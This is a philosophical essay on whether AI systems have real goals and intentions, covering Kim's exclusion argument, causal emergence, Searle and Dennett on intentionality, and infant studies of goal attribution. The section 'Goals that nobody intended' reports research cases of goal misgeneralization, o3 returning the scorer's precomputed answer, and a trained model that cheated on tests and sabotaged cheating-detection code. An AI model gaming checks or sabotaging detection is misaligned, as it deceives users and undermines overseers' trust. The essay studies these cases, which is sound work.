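Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call the step from "it is an X" to "it is just an X" a fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but also money, and a van Gogh is plant pigment in oil but also a work of art. List quotes Dennett's description of a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each "a mindless mechanism". If mindless parts ruled out agency, not even people would be agents.

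According to *Deflating Deflationism*, a mechanical explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if the two compete and the mechanical one is better. We don't usually think that an account of a man's neurons competes with the explanation that he went to the kitchen because he was hungry. Anyone who thinks that an account of a language model's matrix multiplications competes with an explanation in terms of its beliefs must therefore either say the same about neurons or explain the difference. There may well be a difference, and a skeptic could say, for instance, that people have bodies to keep alive. But her argument would then depend on bodies rather than on the fact that the model works by matrix multiplication.

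The mechanical explanation is also probably no better, because although it is simpler, it hardly tells us what to expect. Suppose a model reads a story in which someone moves a girl's marble without her knowing, and it correctly answers that she will look where she left it. The model may have a general ability to work out what people believe, or it may have matched the story to similar ones in its training data. If it has the general ability, we should expect it to cope with an unfamiliar version of the story too, but if it only matched the story, it may not. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help us predict which will happen, because that is true in both cases.

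Cappelen and Dever also consider a skeptic who adds the premise that next-token prediction fully explains everything the system does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the skeptic has conceded that the system does these things, and if it doesn't, she has assumed what she set out to prove.

This argument is incomplete because the skeptic can describe what needs explaining in neutral terms, such as the appearance of the word "Paris" on a screen, which both sides agree happened. If the calculation was enough to make it happen, she can reasonably ask what a belief contributed.

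### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim asked this question about people. Suppose a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water. In simplified form, his argument runs:

1. Her thirst is not identical to any physical state of her brain, since creatures with very different brains can be thirsty too.
2. Her thirst depends on her physical state, so it couldn't have been different unless something physical had been different.
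3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Some state of her brain was therefore enough to move her arm.
4. If an event has one sufficient cause, nothing else causes it, except in cases like that of a man whose heart two bullets hit at the same moment.
5. Her reaching for the glass is not like the case of the two bullets.
6. Therefore her thirst did not cause her to reach for the glass.

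Kim didn't want to accept this conclusion. He thought the argument showed that beliefs and desires can cause things only if they are physical states, which means giving up the first premise. The accounting program's goal could then be whichever activations function as a goal, and it would cause the edits because those activations do. *Deflating Deflationism* notes that many philosophers would rather accept that actions have two sufficient causes than give up mental causes. Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting something isn't responsible for his reaching for it, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world".

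The argument also raises a problem for anyone who says that the program only multiplies matrices, because matrix multiplication isn't the lowest level either. Different chips do the same multiplication with different patterns of current, just as different brains can all be thirsty. If a sufficient cause at a lower level means that the program's goal causes nothing, then the currents mean that the multiplication causes nothing either. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication explains the output has already accepted that a higher-level description can identify a cause.

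### The pigeon and the voter

Stephen Yablo replied to the exclusion argument in 1992 with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect required and leave out what made no difference. By that standard, "scarlet" is too specific, "colored" is too general because the pigeon ignores blue, and "red" is about right. Being red and being scarlet also aren't separate causes, as two bullets would be, because being scarlet is one way of being red.

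In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a related idea into a test. As List restates it, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

- Without that state, the person would not have performed the action.
- With that state, in other similar circumstances, the person would still have performed it.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention passes both parts of the test, but the exact state of her neurons fails the first, because if that state had been slightly different, she would probably still have intended to vote yes and raised her arm. Here the difference-maker is the higher-level state rather than the lower-level one, which is the opposite of what Kim's argument would lead us to expect.

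The difference-maker can also be at the lower level. If a person's arm went up only when one particular pattern of neurons carried her intention to raise it, and stayed down when any other pattern carried it, the difference-maker would be the pattern rather than the intention. Which level contains the difference-maker depends on the facts of the case, so an engineer can investigate it for a language-model agent.

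Suppose the accounting program concludes that the fault is in the tax module and opens that module. The engineer repeats this step a hundred times with small changes to the wording of the log, keeping only changes that leave the program's written conclusion the same. It opens the tax module in 97 runs. In another hundred runs, she changes the evidence to point to payroll, and it opens the payroll module in 95. These results would be good evidence that the program's judgment makes a difference to which module it opens. But if replacing "error" with "failure" makes it open something else while it still writes that the fault is in the tax module, the exact wording matters more than the judgment.

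Kim's defenders can reply that making a difference to an effect is not the same as producing it. On their view, a cause has to bring about its effect through a physical process, and only the currents in the chip do that. They can therefore accept every result of the engineer's experiment. However, they would also have to say that light of a particular wavelength produced the pigeon's response and that redness played no part in producing it.

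A different problem for proportionality is that the condition that best fits an effect may not seem like its cause. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever it sees something red or someone tickles it, and at no other time. The condition "sees something red or is being tickled" fits its pecking better than redness does, but few people would call it the cause. Yablo's principle therefore needs some limit on which properties can count as causes, much as we had to limit what a utility function can depend on.

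### An eight-state example

In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel compares levels by calculating the effective information of each. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often, and measures how much knowing the next state reduces her uncertainty about the state she chose. A light switch with two positions has 1 bit of effective information over its bulb. A dial with 256 settings, each of which gives a different brightness, has 8 bits.

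Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, possibly the same one. From the eighth it never moves. It takes 3 bits to say which of the eight states the experimenter chose. One time in eight, the next state is the eighth, and she can tell that the system started there. Otherwise it could have started in any of the other seven, which leaves log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits unknown. The effective information is therefore

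3 − (7/8) × 2.81 = 0.54 bits.

Suppose we treat the first seven states as a single state, A, and call the eighth B. Each always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, she can always tell from the next state which one she chose, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description leaves out detail but has more effective information than the detailed one. Hoel calls this causal emergence and compares it to an error-correcting code, which carries fewer distinct messages but does so reliably.

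The same thing can happen without any randomness, which is important for computers. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs are on. Grouping the gates raises the effective information from 2.43 bits to 3, because many detailed states lead to the same next state. The effect depends on which grouping is used. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this research, gives an example in which one grouping raises effective information from 1.15 bits to 1.55 and another lowers it to 0.18.

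Critics object that the result depends on how often the experimenter chooses each state. In the eight-state example, she chose the eighth state one time in eight before the grouping and half the time afterwards. We can separate the two changes by calculating the effective information for each combination, with the first seven states sharing the remaining choices equally:

| Description | She chooses the eighth state one time in eight | She chooses the eighth state half the time |
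| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight separate states | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |
| Two groups | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |

The grouping makes no difference in this example. The whole gain comes from choosing the eighth state more often. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) similarly distinguishes interventions, which enter the theory only in the definition of effective information, from the grouping, which applies to ordinary distributions over states.

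Hoel acknowledges that choosing a coarser model "warps" the distribution of interventions. He answers the objection that the experimenter imposes the emergence on the system by saying that nature may intervene on systems with a distribution of its own. If something in the environment puts the system into its eighth state half the time, 1 bit is the right figure for both the detailed and the grouped descriptions, so the grouped one is shorter but no more informative. Its brevity still matters on Dennett's view, which makes compression the mark of a real pattern, but it doesn't show that the higher level has extra causal power.

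*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) revises the theory to compare a series of descriptions instead of just two. States merge step by step from the most detailed description to the coarsest, and the gains at each step are added up. On this theory, a system can have causes at several levels at once. A gain at some level would still not be evidence of agency, because the eight-state system shows a gain by Hoel's original measure and has no goals.

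### Choice in a system that follows fixed rules

According to List, the sciences of human behavior explain what people do by assuming that a person has several options, evaluates them in light of her goals, and chooses one on that basis. If our best explanations of voters or consumers require these steps, he argues, we have good reason to think that people really make choices, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is a reason to think that gravity exists. He applies the same standard to AI systems. An engineer can describe a computer as running software without denying that electricity flows through its chips, and List thinks that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals can likewise be correct at its own level.

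List argues that even a computer following a fixed algorithm can have more than one option, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose the accounting program can be in either of two detailed states, one of which always leads it to open the tax module and the other the payroll module. At a higher level, both states may count as "has read the crash report and hasn't decided where to look". A program in that higher-level state could go on to open either module, although each detailed state allows only one.

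Even a spinning coin has this kind of openness. If all we know is that it is spinning, it can land on heads or tails, though its exact motion may determine the result. List can answer that having two possible outcomes doesn't make the coin an agent, because it doesn't evaluate its options.

List also denies that we should ascribe free will to a chess computer or a thermostat. We can describe the chess computer as following a fixed rule from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. But he admits in a footnote that if we can state this rule only by mentioning what the computer maximizes, we may not have eliminated choice from the description. AlphaZero's weights specify the rule without reference to a goal, but no opponent could follow the calculation, so it is less clear what List should say about AlphaZero.

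For more complex AI systems, List suggests that ascribing choice may be justified if explanations without it are practically infeasible. This seems too generous. Nobody can explain a hurricane molecule by molecule, but meteorologists explain it with pressure and temperature, not desires. When the lowest-level explanation fails, we have reason to look for a higher-level one, which may or may not involve goals.

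### Which higher level?

Cappelen and Dever think we can decide whether language models are agents without first settling these questions. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions, and infer from it that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, goals and intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

They stress that they are offering evidence of a mind, not a definition of one, so Block's lookup machine doesn't refute them. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand is strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be in the same position.

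But learning more can undermine evidence of this kind, as footage of someone else stabbing the victim would. Cappelen and Dever say that the answers to their questions don't depend on any details of ChatGPT's inner workings. Their case against "just an X" doesn't support such a strong claim. Finding a list of stored repairs inside the accounting program, for example, would be a good reason to doubt that it had worked out what was wrong. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophy has assumptions about humans built into it. But it also holds that people's judgments about chatbots, which Cappelen and Dever start from, reflect similar assumptions.

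The replies to Kim are limited because they also apply to things that aren't agents. A rock breaks a window because it is heavy and moving fast, and the exact arrangement of its atoms makes no difference. A thermostat switches on the heating because the room is below 18 degrees, regardless of how each air molecule is moving. These higher-level causes pass the tests of Yablo and of List and Menzies, but they don't involve a belief or a desire unless we already think that thermostats have them. A bacterium's tumbling may depend on how active its receptors are overall, and not on which ones are active, but that is still a chemical cause.

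Even if the accounting program has real higher-level causes, they may not be goals. The main rival to "it wants the tests to pass" may be a rule like "after a failed test, it edits the file that the error message names". That rule is just as far removed from the weights as the goal is, and it may predict most of the same commands.

An engineer could test whether a habit or a goal better explains the program's behavior by giving it the same code and failing test, but asking it to make the failure easier to reproduce so that a colleague can study it. If the program still edits the named file to remove the bug, the habit explains its behavior better than any goal does. If it leaves the bug alone and writes a shorter test that triggers it, its behavior has changed with the task in a way the habit can't explain.

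## Whether an AI system's purposes are borrowed from its designers

Suppose the accounting program passes that test by leaving the bug alone when the engineer asks for a failure that is easier to reproduce. This is evidence that it has a goal, but the goal seems to have come from her. She chose it, she can replace it with a single sentence, and the developers trained the model to do what users ask. One could conclude that the purpose is hers and the program has none of its own.

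### Thirst, a lawn and a French sentence

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way a thought, a desire or a sentence is about something. John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), distinguishes three uses of such language by comparing these sentences:

- "I am now thirsty." If this is true, the speaker has a desire to drink, whatever anyone else thinks about her. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality.
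- "My lawn is thirsty." This is a harmless figure of speech. The lawn has no desires, so its intentionality is merely "as-if".
- "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty.'" The French words really do mean this, but only because French speakers use them that way. Their intentionality is derived.

By this standard, the accounting program's reports have derived intentionality, because their words mean what English speakers mean by them. Saying that the program wants the tests to pass describes as-if intentionality, like saying that a thermostat perceives that the room has cooled, which is one of Searle's examples. People who say that a machine's goals are really its makers' goals often confuse derived with as-if intentionality. A program with a derived goal does have a goal, although it comes from someone else, whereas if the goal is as-if, only the engineer has one.

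Searle thinks that anyone who rejects his distinction has to ascribe a mind to everything, including a falling stone that "wants" to reach the center of the earth. This argument doesn't work against Dennett, who denies that his lectern has desires because ascribing them doesn't help to predict it. Searle's better example is a pharmacology journal article that describes the gut as a highly intelligent organ that makes decisions. Thinking of the gut this way may well help a physiologist predict how it will process a meal, but few people would say that it decides things the way a person does.

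### A coin detector in Panama

Searle had used the word "intrinsic" in this way since 1980, and Dennett attacked the idea in 1987 with the example of a coin detector. An American drinks machine contains a device that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q. The device follows the laws of physics in both cases, so accepting a disc is a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want quarters.

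Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama. American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so the device accepts those too. There, it does its job when it accepts a quarter-balboa and makes a mistake when it accepts a US quarter, so state Q has a new meaning even though nothing inside the device has changed.

Dennett says that the meaning of Q changed at a time that depends on why the device is there. If the local drinks company chose the device because it could detect balboas, it detects the first one correctly. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, and it acquires its new function only when someone notices that it is useful. He thinks there is no deeper fact about what Q means.

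Searle and Fodor could accept all this, because they think artifacts have only derived intentionality. They disagree with Dennett when he says the same about people. Suppose someone moves a man named Jones to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses, and he sees one. He may falsely believe he is seeing a horse, or correctly believe he is seeing a schmorse. Philosophers who believe in intrinsic intentionality think there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thinks we can only interpret Jones, as we do the coin detector, and that sometimes there will be no right answer.

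### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett then asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You could hibernate in a capsule until 2401, but it would need power and protection for four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. A fixed shelter wouldn't protect you if someone decided to build a freeway through it. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule and can move away from danger.

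You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, recognize threats, and decide when to cooperate with robots guarding other sleepers. It will set itself goals you never thought of, and some of its projects may take a century. It may even turn against your purposes, for example if another robot persuades it to serve some other cause.

Someone who thinks artifacts have only borrowed purposes must say this robot never really wants or plans anything. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes our own bodies in much the same way, as survival machines that evolved to preserve genes. We also make our own plans and can ignore our genes' interests. Dennett concludes that our purposes derive from natural selection just as the robot's derive from you. If our purposes are still real, a purpose can be real even though it came from somewhere else.

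Searle rejects the comparison because he thinks natural selection, unlike the robot's designer, has no purposes for us to borrow. Before Darwin, people said that a plant turns its leaves toward the sun in order to survive. We now know that a hormone turns the leaves and that plants whose leaves turn this way are more likely to survive, so survival is a result of the turning, not its purpose. For Searle, even "the function of the heart is to pump blood" describes the same facts as "the heart causes the pumping of blood", and adds only that we value survival.

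This is a good reply, but Searle then needs something else to make human purposes intrinsic, and he chooses consciousness. He holds that a state is mental only if it is conscious or could become so. A bacterium's search for sugar is then presumably as-if, although nobody designed the bacterium and Barandiaran and colleagues trace its norms to its own need to keep existing. An artifact, however, could have desires of its own. Searle imagines engineers who build conscious robots for a production line and find them miserable. So the fact that people made the accounting program can't be his whole reason for denying that it wants anything. He would have to say that it isn't conscious, and that reason would be just as good if the program had come together by chance.

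Fodor tried to explain what thoughts are about without mentioning designers or evolution. A woman who mistakes a cow for a horse may think "horse". On Fodor's account, her thought is still about horses, since cows can trigger it only because horses do, while horses would trigger it even if cows never did. Dennett objects that this doesn't show that her thought means "horse" rather than "horse or something that looks like one". Even if Fodor can answer him, Fodor's condition doesn't depend on who made the thinker, so a state in the accounting program's network could meet it if payroll errors triggered the state only because tax errors did, and not the other way round.

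### Whether training gives a system functions of its own

The philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a thing's proper function by its history, as what natural selection, or some similar process, selected things of its kind for. Hearts pump blood and also make a sound, but our ancestors' hearts helped them survive by pumping, so pumping is the function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can say that it has failed. Searle would say that the word "failed" brings in our own values. But hearts spread because they pumped, not because of their sound, and that is a fact about the past whether or not anyone values survival.

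Training partly resembles natural selection. If part of the accounting program's network detects failing tests, it is probably there because earlier versions of it helped to earn reward. We explain hearts in the same way, by how earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce. Unlike animals, though, successive versions of a network don't compete or reproduce, and people choose what training rewards. That choice doesn't by itself show that the network's purposes are borrowed, since breeders chose which dogs would have puppies, and a retriever's desire to fetch a ball still belongs to the retriever.

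If training is the right kind of selection, it can also give a system a function that its makers didn't want. Suppose the developers wanted only working software but rewarded the model whenever the tests passed. On Millikan's account, the part of the model that registers failing tests then has the function of helping to pass tests.

Dretske required that a system's states get their function from its own learning. He said that Dennett's robot could not have original intentionality when it was created, but could acquire it by learning during its first days or years of service. A trained network seems better able to meet this requirement than a preprogrammed robot, because the network's states get their roles through learning from the start.

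Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between when a state is still acquiring its meaning and when it can misrepresent something. Engineers draw something like this line for a network when they freeze its weights. But a language-model agent keeps learning from what it reads during each task, so the problem returns there. Dennett sees no reason to count learning but not evolution as a source of meaning. He gives the example of a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Trial and error among its ancestors did what learning does within one lifetime.

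### Goals that nobody intended

The designers of a trained system choose what to reward, but the system may learn to pursue something else. In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the network still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

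In another experiment that year, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit colored spheres in a certain order, alongside an expert it could follow. They then replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the guide anyway and kept losing reward.

Neither result came from a badly chosen reward, since the CoinRun network earned its reward only for getting the coin. A skeptic could reasonably say that a small network in a simple game had just acquired a habit of running to the right. Finding out whether it was aiming at the end of the level would take further experiments, such as blocking the usual route.

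Some later cases involve models that can also describe what people wanted. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. In one run, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it instead of speeding up the program. When METR asked about such behavior, o3 acknowledged that this was not what the user intended. So o3 doesn't seem to have acted out of ignorance of the user's purpose, though its later answer is weak evidence of what guided it at the time.

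Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat on the tests, after giving it texts that described how. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do harmful things that the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging code for detecting cheating. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other harmful behavior disappeared. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Nature* in 2026. They trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. What a model learns to pursue can therefore depend on more than which actions its developers reward.

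Such goals could be borrowed even though no person had them in mind. If a misprinted timetable gives 9:15 as a train's departure time, nobody at the railway meant that, but the figure still gets its meaning from the way people use timetables. However, a timetable doesn't make the train leave at 9:15, whereas the CoinRun network may really steer toward the end of the level. If it does, no human convention makes that place its target. Kenton and colleagues would treat the training process as the agent, but that process rewarded getting the coin, not reaching the end of the level. A critic can still say that the network's goal is only as-if, but she needs a reason that doesn't depend on who built the network, such as Searle's appeal to consciousness.

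Millikan's account suggests that the network is malfunctioning. Running to the right earned a reward because it led to the coin, so the function of running right is plausibly to get coins. But such a function may differ from what a system is trying to do. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet a couple who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want. A history of selection can explain how a system came to have a goal without determining what the goal is.

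### Libraries and new names

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle thinks the meaning of language rests on the more basic intentionality of the mind. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether text from a language model could get its meaning entirely from human minds. They start from Alison Gopnik and her coauthors' idea that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses. Their version, which they call bibliotechnism, adds that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

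It is easy to accept that a copy takes its meaning from the original. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, his name on the copy still refers to him. But language models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another one at random. "Plato was born in 1564" is new and false, but it has a meaning, because the program copied the words and kept the structure of the sentence. If a program that picked every word at random produced the same sentence by a fluke, they judge that it would mean nothing. Language models are more like the first program. They write intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text that people wrote, and they would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

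New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and give true facts about that person under an invented name. It described a "Marion Starlight" who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but presumably no text in the training data uses that name for him. They also consider a model that draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts, which did not exist before. On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it. If the model has no intentions, someone else must supply this one, and Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each candidate:

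- People who rate a model's answers during training might supply it. But models without such training can probably invent names too.
- The model's creators might supply it, just as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including ones nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning.
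- The user might supply it through the prompt. But a random process could produce the same prompt, and they think the new name would still refer.
- Readers might supply it, which they consider the most promising answer. But if a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rainy days, listeners could learn from it, though the frog would not be speaking English.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that designers' intentions give a system's output its meaning. In its example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account. When their bank's computer writes to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either of them in mind. Similarly, the designers of ChatGPT built it to answer questions with true sentences, which the paper treats as ChatGPT's proper function in Millikan's sense. An accidental duplicate of ChatGPT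 would therefore say nothing true. This account explains how names can refer without anyone thinking of their bearers, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two teams. If the designers' purpose gives text its meaning, the same output can be meaningful from one team's model and meaningless from the other's.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the new names language models produce are some evidence that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretivists understand them. They also have some sympathy for the reply that the new names don't refer to anything. The evidence seems weakest in the case meant to rule out the user as the source of the reference, where the request for a new name came about by chance. It is much less natural to think that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in that case than when a person has asked for the name.

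A name that guides later actions would be better evidence. Suppose the accounting program finds two bugs with the same symptoms and calls one "the March bug" in its notes. Three hours later, it uses the note to go back to the right bug. The program got the words "March" and "bug" from people, but no user, trainer or reader connected them with this fault.

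## How people come to see goals in things, and how far that is evidence

People see goals in things quickly. An engineer who finds the phrase "the March bug" in the accounting program's notes may start to think of the program as a colleague before she has checked whether the note led it back to the right fault. But some arguments about AI depend on people judging goals well. Cappelen and Dever, for instance, start from the everyday judgment that ChatGPT answers questions. Interpretivists appeal to the best interpretation, not any particular person's, but people are the only interpreters we have, so it matters what makes them see goals.

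### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others all described the shapes as living things, usually people, though two described them as birds.

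Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the rectangle out of fear or for protection. Half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman.

Viewers in this experiment were wrong to see anger in the cardboard shapes. Heider and Simmel were testing which movements led to which interpretations, not whether the interpretations were correct. But the film did contain a pattern that viewers could describe correctly. When Heider and Simmel list its scenes, they write that the large triangle "chases" the others, because a purely geometric description would be too complicated. By Dennett's standard, a description that saves so many words identifies something real. The purpose behind the pattern presumably belonged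 to the people who moved the cardboard.

A third group of 44 women saw the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One wrote about a prisoner whose executioner comes to his cell, another about parents arguing over a child, and another about Man, Woman and Evil. This suggests that many people independently seeing the same goal is stronger evidence than one person seeing an agent. However, this group was asked what kind of person each shape was, so it would have been hard to answer without mentioning people. Heider and Simmel don't report how viewers described the reversed film without that hint.

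### What surprises a baby

Psychologists have tested what infants expect of moving shapes because infants, unlike adults, haven't seen many films or heard many stories about fights and jealousy. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so an experimenter shows a baby the same event until the baby loses interest, then changes something and measures how long the baby looks.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which one-year-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a block to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the block, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. A baby who had only memorized the movement should have found the straight path more surprising, but the babies looked longer at the jump. In a control group, the block had stood behind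 the small circle, so the circle had always jumped over nothing. Those babies looked about equally long at both events. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same results for nine-month-olds.

The two groups saw the same jump, but only the first group could make sense of it as the shortest available way to the large circle. The researchers concluded that infants assume agents act efficiently given the obstacles they face. One-year-olds also use this assumption to work out things they can't see. When a screen hid the space under the jump, they looked longer if that space turned out to be empty than if it contained an obstacle. In another animation, a large ball chased a small one off the screen. When the experimenters revealed where the balls had gone, babies looked longer if the large ball went past the small one than if it stopped there.

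Despite the title of the 1995 paper, Csibra and his colleagues came to doubt that babies need to think about minds to see goals in things. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) opens with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a desire. Csibra argues that the first kind of explanation is enough to account for how long the babies looked, because the goal and the obstacles are enough to predict what the ball will do. An engineer who says the accounting program is editing a file to get the tests to pass may likewise be explaining the edit by its result, without attributing any inner state to the program.

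Amanda Woodward found in 1998 that infants are more selective about real objects. Six- and nine-month-olds watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then the toys swapped places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the new toy than when it reached to the new place for the old toy, as if they expected it to keep going for the same toy. They showed no such expectation when a rod or mechanical claw did the reaching. Woodward took this to mean that young infants see goals only in familiar human actions. If so, this early tendency would be a poor starting point for judging whether machines have goals.

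Later experiments count against such a strict limit. In *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003) contrast this limit with the view that babies respond to how an action unfolds. In one experiment, a person dropped the back of her hand onto a toy, an unfamiliar way to take hold of something. Six-month-olds treated the toy as her goal if the movement also carried it to a new place.

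### Moving by itself, answering back and taking another route

Many psychologists have suspected that infants see goals in whatever moves by itself. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) tested this with 42 one-year-olds in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*. The babies watched a yellow circle strike a red one, which flew over a column and landed next to a blue circle. The column's height changed from trial to trial, and the red circle always just cleared it. Once the column was gone, the babies looked longer at the old curved path than at a straight one, so they seem to have seen a goal in the red circle's movement even though they could see that the yellow circle had set it moving.

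Self-propulsion made more difference when the movement was ambiguous. Biro and colleagues showed 83 other one-year-olds a red circle that went straight to the blue one, as a rolling ball or an agent might. For half the babies, it set off as soon as the yellow circle touched it. For the rest, it waited half a second, so it seemed to start by itself. Only the babies who saw the delay showed clear expectations afterwards. They looked longer when the red circle hopped over nothing than when it jumped over an obstacle, but also longer than when it bumped into one. Biro and colleagues hadn't predicted this. They suggest that the babies couldn't tell whether the red circle was heading for the blue one or getting away from the yellow one, but admit that they thought of this explanation afterwards.

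Another cue is equifinality, reaching the same end by different routes, which Nagel would have called plasticity. Biro and colleagues describe a study in which infants of six and a half months saw a goal in the movements of a person and a humanoid robot, but not in those of a self-moving box. When Csibra repeated the experiment with a box that went around an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, even six-month-olds saw a goal. Infants had apparently seen a goal in the humanoid robot's movements without this variation, which suggests that a humanlike shape can partly make up for missing evidence in the movement.

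In experiments Csibra describes, one-year-olds also followed the "gaze" of a nonhuman object that reacted to their movements and sounds. Beier and Carey (2013) conclude that infants detect agents differently when they watch two other things respond to each other. In both cases, seeing an exchange is enough, without an obstacle or a destination.

These cues can conflict. Suppose one disc darts about unpredictably and another follows it at a steady speed. The first looks more alive if we go by self-propelled movement, since the second could be a simple heat-seeking device. But the second keeps adjusting its path to reach something.

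### The chase that people miss

Researchers can check whether observers are right when they see a chase. In *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009), Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl programmed one shape, the wolf, to pursue another, the sheep, among other moving shapes. They varied how far the wolf could stray from heading straight for the sheep. People readily spotted a wolf that headed almost straight for its target, but began to miss it as it strayed further, even when it was still closing in. When people steered the sheep, they did worst against wolves that moved directly enough to catch them but not directly enough to be noticed.

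People have to search for even an obvious chase. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each additional object on the screen slowed people's search for a chase about twice as much as it slowed their search for objects of the same color. People also see faster objects as more alive, even when the difference in speed is an illusion (Szego, 2009). Perception also varies with the observer. *Chasing the supernatural* (Bai, Weisman and colleagues, 2025) found that how people perceive animacy in moving shapes is related to their spiritual experiences.

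### Working backwards from actions to goals

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a mathematical model of how people infer goals. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer does the reverse, by asking which goal would have made the observed action a sensible one. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation).

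The model assumes that agents usually take the better option but sometimes don't. For example, the probability of an action can be proportional to exp(−βc), where c is the number of steps the agent needs to reach its goal if it starts with that action, and β is how reliably the agent avoids extra steps.

Suppose a dot in a maze can first go up or right, and its goal is either A or B. A wall blocks the direct way to B. If β is 1, the dot takes the shorter route about 88 percent of the time when the other is two steps longer:

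| Goal | Steps if it first goes up | Steps if it first goes right | Chance that it goes up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 4 | 12% |
| B, with a solid wall | 8 | 10 | 88% |
| B, with a gap in the wall | 8 | 6 | 12% |

The dot goes up. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is going to B is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 88 percent. If the wall has a gap, going up is a poor start for either goal, and the probability stays at 50 percent. Whether the movement is evidence of the dot's goal therefore depends on the obstacles, much as it did for the babies who watched the jumping circle. The probability also depends on where the dot has gone before. If it has gone to A nine times out of ten, the probability of B is only 45 percent even with a solid wall.

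Baker and colleagues showed people figures moving through simple mazes with three marked goals and asked them to rate how likely each goal was. The best version of their model, which allowed an agent to change its goal along the way, had a correlation above 0.9 with the average ratings. When a figure turned back halfway, people supposed it had changed its goal rather than trying to explain its whole path by a single one.

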